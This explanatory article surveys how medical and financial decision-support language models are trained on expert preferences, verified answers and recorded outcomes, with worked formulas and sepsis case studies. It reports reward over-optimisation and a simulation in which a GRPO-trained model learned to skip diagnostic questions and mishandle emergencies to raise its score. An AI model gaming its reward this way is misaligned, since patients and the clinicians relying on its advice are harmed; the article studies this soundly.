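# Training clinical and financial decision-support systems on expert preferences: does it make their recommendations safer?

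## Preference training and decision support: the basics

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options for a professional or client, who makes the final decision. Many newer systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues and then adapted to answer questions. Developers increasingly use preference training as part of this adaptation. They show physicians, financial advisers or other experts several answers to the same case, record which answer the experts prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like it. This method appeals to developers in medicine and finance because experts know a good deal about sound practice that nobody has managed to write down as rules, but that doesn't establish whether it reduces harm to patients and clients.

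Suppose a 72-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. Her doctor has to choose an antibiotic now, but the laboratory will need a day or more to identify the bacterium. A broad-spectrum drug kills more kinds of bacteria than a narrow one, which may miss the cause of her infection, but it also encourages resistance and can upset the gut badly enough to cause a new infection. Her kidneys work poorly, so a normal dose of some drugs would build up in her blood. A decision-support system uses her record to recommend a drug and a dose, with reasons, and the doctor accepts or overrides the recommendation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such a system in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, using past pneumonia cases from several hospitals.

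Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest for twenty years and wants to know which fund to buy. One fund charges 0.2% a year and another charges 1%. If both grow at 5% a year before fees, the client ends with about $255,000 in the cheaper fund and $219,000 in the more expensive one. An adviser may still prefer the more expensive fund, for a good reason (it falls less in a crash, and this client tends to sell in crashes) or a bad one (it pays the adviser's firm). The client may not learn which reason it was for many years, if ever.

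### Learning from example answers

Before any expert compares anything, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. If $x$ is the case and $y$ the example answer, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or pieces of words), training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The lower this loss, the more probable the expert's answer has become. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe from which most later work descends, and their SFT stage used example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

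SFT gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't show it which answers would have been worse. A model tuned on a hospital's past prescriptions will copy all of them, including full doses wrongly given to patients with failing kidneys. Comparisons between answers add the missing information. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a particular text, while preference training works on whole answers and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

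### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. Developers sample several answers to the same case, which can differ because the model generates words partly at random. For the woman with pneumonia, answer *a* might recommend a narrower drug at a reduced dose, and answer *b* a broad drug at full dose. A physician marks the better one. To save effort, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

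Some "preference" datasets are built without experts comparing answers. *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) describes a complete medical RLHF pipeline that uses no clinician labelling. It treats the physician's reply from a real dialogue as the preferred answer, and a language model instructed to respond as a non-expert generates the rejected one. The labels therefore show which answer came from a physician, but no physician chose between the two.

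The next step is to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly the judges would rate an answer. Developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number $r$ for each answer. What ties that number to the experts' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. With a gap of 1 it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the recorded pairs.

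This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, which matters a great deal for safety. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so no point on the scale marks where an answer becomes acceptable. Lambert similarly notes that a chosen answer in the data is better than the alternatives shown, but all of them may be wrong. For example, a physician who has to choose between two bad prescriptions still produces a valid training pair.

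The gap also reflects how reliably experts choose *a* over *b*, not how much worse *b* is. If 73% of physicians prefer the tidier of two equally sound answers, the gap is 1. The gap is also 1 if *b* contains a lethal dose that 73% of physicians notice and 27% miss. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases unless developers collect something beyond the choice itself, such as a rating of severity.

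Reward models also make prediction errors. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements were not in the training data, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The penalty for drifting

In the last stage of RLHF the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed without restraint, this invites over-optimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the quality it stands for falls. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, normally the SFT model:

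$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

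This problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their own method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

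The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to that answer's starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the model can give only the two antibiotic answers, it starts out giving *a* 20% of the time, and *a*'s reward is higher by 1.

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of *a* rise, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Probability of *a* after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
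| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

The experts' judgements are the same in every row. What differs is a setting that the developer picks, and it takes the system from recommending the narrow drug about a quarter of the time to recommending it practically always. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it began. A small one lets the reward decide nearly everything, and can turn a habit that 73% of experts share into the only advice the system gives. (Real training stops somewhere short of the exact optimum, but this is the direction in which it pulls.)

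The starting probability also matters because it multiplies the effect of the reward. If the starting model recommends one drug once for every million times it recommends another, the first drug needs a reward about $13.8\beta$ higher for the trained model to recommend both equally often. In practice, the model may never recommend the first drug during training, in which case no expert sees that answer and it receives no reward.

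### DPO, GRPO and rubrics

RLHF is laborious. It involves several models, and fresh answers have to come out of the main one throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues found. Since the optimum expresses the trained model in terms of the reward, one can turn the equation round and express the reward in terms of the trained model: $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward $Z$ cancels, because it is the same for both answers to a case. What remains is a loss that needs only the recorded pairs:

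$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on relative likelihood, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood drops further.

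Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as conventional RLHF in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Medical developers have also adopted it. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes using DPO to stop a model that writes radiology reports from inventing comparisons with earlier scans. DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it is no better than RLHF at distinguishing a lethal dose from a clumsy sentence.

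Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a method for the reinforcement learning stage, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model produces a group of answers to one question, 64 of them in that work, and each receives a score. Training then reinforces an answer according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Four answers scoring 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The group average replaces the separate model that older algorithms train to estimate how good an answer should be. As with pairs, the standard is relative, so training makes the least bad of 64 poor prescriptions more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, an automatic check against a known answer, or a rubric.

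A rubric is a list of criteria, which experts write or check, for scoring an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, a language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Rubric scoring with a single criterion, "matches the known correct answer", is an ordinary right-or-wrong check. The paper's weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the pneumonia case might have one criterion of each sort, with the pitfall being a dose that would poison a patient with weak kidneys. An answer that meets the other three criteria but recommends that dose scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 69%. A weighted sum lets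 an answer's good points offset a dangerous one, unless whoever sets the weights prevents this.

A physician can read a rubric and object to a specific line, which nobody can do with a reward model. Experts may be involved only indirectly, though. For their medical training set, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, working from reference answers. Some qualities are also hard to check with a fixed rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), which itself uses rule-based rewards for training, lists communication, the expression of uncertainty and shared decision-making with patients among the things that may need human judgement. It also warns that feedback from a language model may carry over that model's own preferences and biases.

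### Preferred, correct, and better for the patient

Each of these methods raises some score, but a higher score does not necessarily mean safer recommendations. Whether an expert prefers an answer, whether the answer matches a reference, and whether the patient or client does better because of it are separate questions.

There are decent grounds for hoping that the answers experts prefer will also tend to be correct. Lambert points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so experts can pass on more through comparisons than through examples. Preference training has also improved accuracy in at least some settings. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for the original model. The labellers were contractors working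 on everyday requests, so this is weak evidence about prescribing.

People do not always prefer the more accurate answer. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Clinicians' preferences also depend on more than accuracy and harmlessness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 clinical comparisons and found that these two features accounted for 48.3% of the part of clinicians' preferences that it could explain, while length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.7%. The study calls the latter group "surface" features, but completeness can affect safety, since an answer that omits the adjusted dose for a patient with poor kidney function could kill someone. Even so, roughly half of what a model would learn from such data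 concerns something other than accuracy and harmlessness.

Correctness is also hard to measure because it depends on the reference chosen, and for antibiotics there are several. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's recommendations with what clinicians had prescribed. The review *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a study that instead compared six language models and general practitioners with national guidelines. The practitioners followed the guidelines in only 58–92% of cases. Some probably had a good reason to depart from them and others did so out of bad habit, but a match score treats both alike.

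The remaining candidate is a specialist's opinion. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, found that models agreed with infectious-disease specialists about half the time on average. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because several drugs may suit one patient. A more worrying result comes from a study in the same review that used data from 44 real patients. It found that 16% of GPT-4's recommendations were potentially harmful, some of them because the drug would not have worked against the infection. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems. The rate also describes the potential harm of the advice and doesn't measure whether patients were injured.

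An outcome is what happened to the patient or client: death, treatment failure, kidney damage, an investment loss. A single outcome proves little. The woman with pneumonia may die after the best possible prescription, and a badly chosen fund may have a splendid decade. So the comparison has to be about expected harm over many cases, with severe harms counting for more:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{\text{cases}}\left[\sum_h w_h\, P(h \mid \text{case, decision made with the system})\right]$$

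Here $h$ runs over the possible harms and $w_h$ is the weight of each. One system is safer than another if its $H$ is lower. The weights are a value judgement, and people will disagree about how many rashes are as bad as one kidney failure. The probability depends on the doctor's or client's final decision, so a dangerous recommendation adds nothing to $H$ if every doctor overrides it, but adds its full weight if it is persuasive enough that they accept it without scrutiny. Expert approval is not part of the definition. Suppose physicians prefer one system's answers in 90 cases out of 100 because the reasoning reads better. That system is still less safe than its rival if it causes one more death per thousand patients and prevents no comparable harm.

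The question is whether training a decision-support system on expert preferences lowers $H$ compared with the same system without that training, and what evidence would show this.

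## Choosing what to reward: expert preference, correct answers or outcomes

Rewarding a system for giving the answers experts prefer seems a less direct way to lower $H$ than rewarding it when patients survive and clients do well, or when its answer matches one already known to be correct. The case for using expert preferences rests largely on how often neither of those alternatives is possible.

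### The case for expert preferences

Reference books do not settle many of the questions that a recommendation has to address. Suppose the woman with pneumonia gets a suitable antibiotic but is slightly worse by evening. The system has to advise whether the ward should call the intensive-care team now or check her again in two hours. It also has to find a way to convey that tomorrow's laboratory result may overturn its advice, and to work out which drug suits her if she dreads another gut infection more than a slower recovery. An experienced physician can compare two answers to any of these questions.

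Such decisions do have outcomes, but these come late and reveal little about any one choice. For example, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The records contained up to 20 successive treatment decisions per patient and a single outcome, survival or death, at the end.

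Even a large trial of one strategy may leave its effect unclear. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviews CLOVERS, an American trial with 1,563 patients. Half received less intravenous fluid and earlier vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and half received more fluid first. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before returning home. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths in the first group to 2.6 more. A developer relying on outcomes needs such data on thousands of recommendations, whereas a physician can compare two of them in minutes.

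Outcomes also depend on who received which treatment. Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so in raw records aggressive treatment is correlated with death. Lenders have a similar problem because they see defaults only on the loans they granted.

Finally, experts can notice what an answer leaves out. Advice that never mentions kidney function may seem fine to a lay judge, but a physician who has treated overdoses is more likely to look for it.

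These are good reasons to use expert judgement where other signals are missing, but they don't show that the judgements are right. Outcomes would be closer to what matters if they could be made to work as a reward.

### Learning from recorded outcomes: the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt, a system that learned doses of fluid and vasopressor from data on past patients. Its reward did not include anyone's opinion of a treatment.

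They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from one American teaching hospital and cut each stay into four-hour periods. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' measurements in each period into 750 states, so that patients in one state resembled each other. Five dose levels for each treatment made 25 possible actions. By counting what had happened next in the records, the researchers estimated $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ moves to state $s'$. Survival to 90 days earned +100 and death earned −100. An algorithm then found the action in each state that led to the highest expected reward:

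$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, $R$ is the reward on reaching the next state, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards.

The resulting policy gave less fluid than doctors did and gave vasopressors more often (30% of the time, compared with 17%). On records of 79,073 admissions from other hospitals, its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Survival scores 200 points more than death, so the 27.6-point difference corresponds to roughly 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 16.4% died in hospital. According to the same paper, attempts to find new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed.

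No patient had received the system's treatment, so the figure came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of people treated under an old one. The version that Komorowski and colleagues used, weighted importance sampling, takes a weighted average of the recorded outcomes $R_n$:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

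Each fraction is the new policy's probability of taking the action that patient $n$ received at time $t$, divided by the doctors' probability of taking it. If the new policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement with the doctors makes the product zero, and the patient no longer contributes to the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, only about 1% of patients still contribute after 13 decisions ($0.7^{13} \approx 0.01$).

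Three researchers worked on both the AI Clinician and the study by Gottesman and colleagues, which showed this problem months before the AI Clinician appeared. That study used a similar model trained on the same hospital's records. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate, and their stays were much shorter than usual. Under one version of the method, the highest-scoring policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors. That calculation included only patients whose doctors had never thought they needed either.

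The AI Clinician paper's second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had plotted this relationship for their own model, for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this shape.

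Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-drug policy had also beaten the doctors in most runs of the AI Clinician's own evaluation. They argued that the comparison was biased against the doctors, because when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but is left out of the system's estimate if the system would have done something different. They also tried to reproduce the system, and showed a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This part of the critique is weaker because they showed only one such patient, and because their version used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

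In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made those objections and added that their system clearly hadn't learned to do nothing, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They had also limited it to actions that doctors took reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

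The reply answers the criticism that the system simply withheld treatment, but it doesn't make the estimated benefit reliable. If only 5% of doctors take the recommended action at each step, hardly any patients will have received several in a row, so the records can't show how such patients would have fared.

Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as a normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term have sometimes worsened survival, and that senior doctors often warn juniors against merely making the numbers look good. This part of their reply favours outcomes over expert opinion, because a physician comparing two treatment plans could easily prefer the one with the better short-term numbers.

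### What later sepsis work found

Later methods have the same basic problem. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer systems based on deep neural networks still depend on off-policy evaluation and so lack a reliable benchmark. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy estimates because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very well on them.

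The policies can also be unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that changing the inputs, the length of the time step, the reward or the random seed could significantly change what a sepsis system learned.

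Trials have since tested the AI Clinician's general approach of giving less fluid and more vasopressor. CLOVERS found no clear difference in deaths. ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland that Hamadtalla and colleagues also review, found a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital by day 90 in both groups. These results make a 14-point fall in mortality hard to believe, though they don't refute the AI Clinician, because it varied doses by patient while the trials applied one strategy to everyone. The same review shows how misleading patient records can be. In one American database, 28-day mortality was 30.0% with early vasopressors and 37.8% with later ones, but in a Korean registry it was 47.7% with early vasopressors and 33.6% with later ones.

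Researchers have also taken the AI Clinician itself into hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation in working intensive-care units, and Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a follow-up with 64 participants, doctors and patients combined. A study of that size can show whether the system runs and what doctors think of it, but is too small to detect a plausible change in deaths.

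A more recent system, OVISS (2025), learned when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. It favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examined the system's design. OVISS's projected benefit was an odds ratio for death of 0.81, whereas randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval that includes no benefit. The two measures aren't identical, but the contrast is still large. The records also lacked important facts, such as whether the patient had received the right antibiotic.

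The OVISS reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, so twenty dose reductions over a long stay could roughly cancel a death. The designers presumably added the small rewards because deaths alone gave too sparse a signal, but this reintroduced a judgement about what good progress looks like. Murray and colleagues suggest checking whether the benefit remains when the small rewards cannot outweigh mortality.

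*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested another system, which recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On past records of 6,928 patients, it looked better than the doctors overall. But its advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and among those for whom the viable treatments varied widely, the two groups a doctor would most want help treating.

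Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for a set of complex cases, and 228 critical-care physicians then chose treatments for those cases. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced a treatment that the panel considered optimal 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians working without advice. Because this measures agreement with experts, it can't show whether the system's recommendations are better than the experts' own. The physicians also disagreed with each other, choosing an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, so a system trained on their preferences would depend heavily on which physicians the developer asked.

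### Correct answers and guidelines

Rewarding answers that can be checked avoids much of the trouble with expert preferences. A program can check whether a dose was calculated correctly, whether two drugs interact or whether a patient's allergy rules out a recommendation, and it gives the same result every time. A diagnosis confirmed by later tests can also be used as a correct answer.

In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The model requests tests one at a time, then gives a diagnosis. It earns a reward for a correct diagnosis, and the reward takes the cost of the tests into account. This training improved both accuracy and efficiency.

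They also rewarded honest confidence. If the model states confidence $c$ in a diagnosis, it receives $\log c$ when it is right and $\log(1-c)$ when it is wrong (rescaled, which doesn't affect the argument). Suppose it is right with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c),$$

which is highest when $c = p$. For a model that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns −0.67 on average and stating 90% earns −0.98. So part of "how to state uncertainty" does have an answer key after all. What remains for human judgement is how to explain a 60% chance to a frightened patient.

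Real records also limit this approach. When the model selected a test the patient had never had, the researchers could only have it choose something else. The original doctors' habits therefore restricted what the model could learn, including whether an unusual test would have helped.

Treatment decisions less often have a single correct answer, but a system can be rewarded for agreeing with guidelines. This seems more objective than asking a few physicians, though how much more depends on the recommendation. The 2021 international sepsis guideline weakly suggested adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min, and *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* traces this threshold to expert practice, not randomised evidence. The 2026 edition suggests giving the first fluids before starting vasopressors, a question the 2021 edition didn't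 address, but it bases this on very low certainty evidence. Calling a match with such advice "correct" hides the fact that the system is indirectly learning expert preferences.

Only a trial can improve a threshold like that. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares deaths within 28 days under a low threshold for giving vasopressin and under a threshold four times as high.

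### When the outcome is known exactly

The AI Clinician had problems because nobody knew what would have happened under other treatment. A simulation removes that obstacle, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, November 2026) shows that outcome rewards can fail even in a simulation.

They built three simulated tasks. In the first, the model decides whether to renew a prescription. In the second, it assesses chest or abdominal pain and chooses a response, up to emergency treatment. In the third, it sets the intensity of blood-thinning treatment, weighing clots against bleeding. Each patient has a hidden condition and a set of findings, such as poor kidney function, that are either present or absent. The model asks about one finding at a time until it commits to an action $a$, and its score is

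$$R = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n,$$

where $\mu$ is the hidden condition, $U$ is the usefulness of the action for that condition, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81.

The researchers could calculate the best possible policy exactly because the simulator's probabilities are known. That policy uses an average of 3.9 questions in the diagnostic task. They trained MedGemma, a small medical language model (4 billion parameters), using GRPO with this score as the only reward. The table shows the results on 60 new diagnostic cases.

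| Training | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| GRPO with credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate training for asking and for deciding, final version | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Training on outcomes alone raised the model's overall score, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. In one case of dangerous abdominal pain, the best policy checks four findings, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital, which scores 0.17.

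An average can hide this because only two of the 60 cases were high-risk. Handling both as badly as that one would lower the overall average by 0.022, while dropping one question from every case would raise it by 0.03, provided the other decisions stayed the same.

The best policy maximises the same score and asks more than twice as many questions, so the problem was in how the model learned from the score. GRPO gives every step of a conversation the same credit, based on the final result, so it does not identify which question mattered. Every question carries a definite penalty, however, and stopping early is an easy way to avoid it.

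Murphy and Saenz therefore added a training bonus after each answer, equal to $\lambda$ times the reduction in uncertainty about the hidden condition. They measured uncertainty as entropy, $-\sum_\mu p(\mu)\log p(\mu)$. If an answer moves the odds between two conditions from 50:50 to 90:10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the system receives a bonus of about 0.07, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking the question. It receives no bonus for repeating a question. Test scores excluded the bonus, so the higher scores in the table reflect better decisions under the original measure.

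The bonus helped most clearly on the 35 moderate-risk cases. The share in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score rose from 38% with outcome-only training to 67% with the bonus. On high-risk cases, the bonus only returned the model to its starting performance, and the model still asked far fewer questions than the best policy.

The bonus also needed tuning for each task. In the blood-thinning task, the best policy uses about 2.8 questions. The trained model averaged 1.2 with $\lambda = 0.03$, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. Even at 0.1, its average score was slightly lower than with outcome-only training. Training question-asking and decision-making separately produced a model that handled emergencies well at its best point, but the researchers had picked that point using the test cases. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared and the number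 of questions was too high.

For prescription renewals, first learning from demonstrations of careful questioning did not prevent the model from getting worse on high-risk patients either. After outcome-only GRPO, its overall score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032, and the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.8 to 1.3. The bonus for informative questions barely helped on this task, leaving the high-risk score at 0.043.

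In a last experiment, the researchers removed 70% of the emergencies from the demonstrations for the diagnostic task. The resulting model scored well on average (0.337) but poorly on emergencies (−0.285). Further training with the bonus raised the emergency score to 0.092, but the share of emergencies in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best score fell from 100% to 14%. When the researchers removed every emergency, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reward.

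These results compare training methods and don't measure effects on patient care. The cases are synthetic, the simulated patients always answer accurately, and no clinical experts validated the usefulness scores. The diagnostic test set has only two high-risk cases, too few for reliable estimates. The researchers repeated only the main diagnostic comparison, three times, and used one small model throughout. They also never trained a model on expert preferences, so the study can't show whether doing so is safer than the methods they tested.

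The simulation does show that rewarding outcomes does not automatically solve the problem of biased preferences. The model learned to skip questions that matter in emergencies, even though the simulated outcomes were immediate, exact and free of the confounding that undermined the AI Clinician's evaluation. A physician who sees only the final recommendation might miss the same fault. When advice depends on gathering information, experts need to compare whole conversations, including which questions the system did not ask.

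### Matching the signal to the recommendation

Most recommendations combine parts that a program can check with parts that need judgement, so a mixture of rewards usually makes more sense than a single one. The matches below are based on the strengths and failures of each reward signal. No trial has compared these mixtures by their effect on patients or clients.

| Recommendation | Suitable signal | Reason |
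|---|---|---|
| Dose limits, drug interactions, allergies | Automatic check that an answer must pass | The answer is known, and good style should not be able to offset a dangerous dose |
| Diagnosis that later tests confirmed | Correct answer, plus a reward for accurate confidence | Both are checkable, but rare emergencies need their own score |
| Which question or test comes next | Final result, credit for informative questions, and expert review of the whole conversation | A reward for the result alone can teach the system to stop too soon |
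| Treatment for which trials support the guideline | Agreement with the guideline, with experts judging exceptions | The evidence is stronger than one physician's opinion but may not fit every patient |
| Treatment without good trials, such as the timing of vasopressors in sepsis | Expert comparisons that allow "uncertain", with past records used to suggest ideas for trials | Guidelines may repeat habit, and estimates from records can favour absurd policies |
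| When to escalate care | Expert comparisons with a rating of how serious each error would be, checked against later deterioration | There is no answer key, and missing an emergency is much worse than a needless call |
| Explaining uncertainty and trade-offs | Judgements from experts and patients, with the stated probabilities checked separately | Experts know the risks, but patients know which ones they would accept |
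| Investments and loans | Automatic checks of fees and legal limits, plus independent expert judgement of suitability | Returns are noisy and slow to arrive, and lenders never see how rejected applicants would have repaid |

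## Collecting judgements from experts

A developer collecting expert judgements must decide whom to ask, what to show them, what kind of answer to request and whether to reveal the patient's outcome. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one large effort in enough detail, including hours and pay, to see how each choice affects the data.

### Which experts

Lyu and colleagues started with 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two competing answers. They used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the 7,034 that needed medical knowledge. The source datasets already recorded which answer ordinary users preferred, but the researchers had three physicians judge every pair again. The physicians' choices matched the users' only 60–64% of the time.

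Physicians agreed with each other more often, though not by a wide margin. All three made the same choice for 55.2% of pairs, and the rest split two to one. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees, so two physicians picked at random would agree on 55.2% + 44.8%/3, or about 70%, of the examples. The usual way to correct for lucky agreement is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

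Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Lyu and colleagues report 0.47, which they call moderate. If physicians could only choose one answer or the other, the reported percentages would give a kappa of at most about 0.40, so the physicians may also have had the option of a tie. The majority's choice became the label, so almost half the labels differ from the choice of one of the three physicians who looked at the case.

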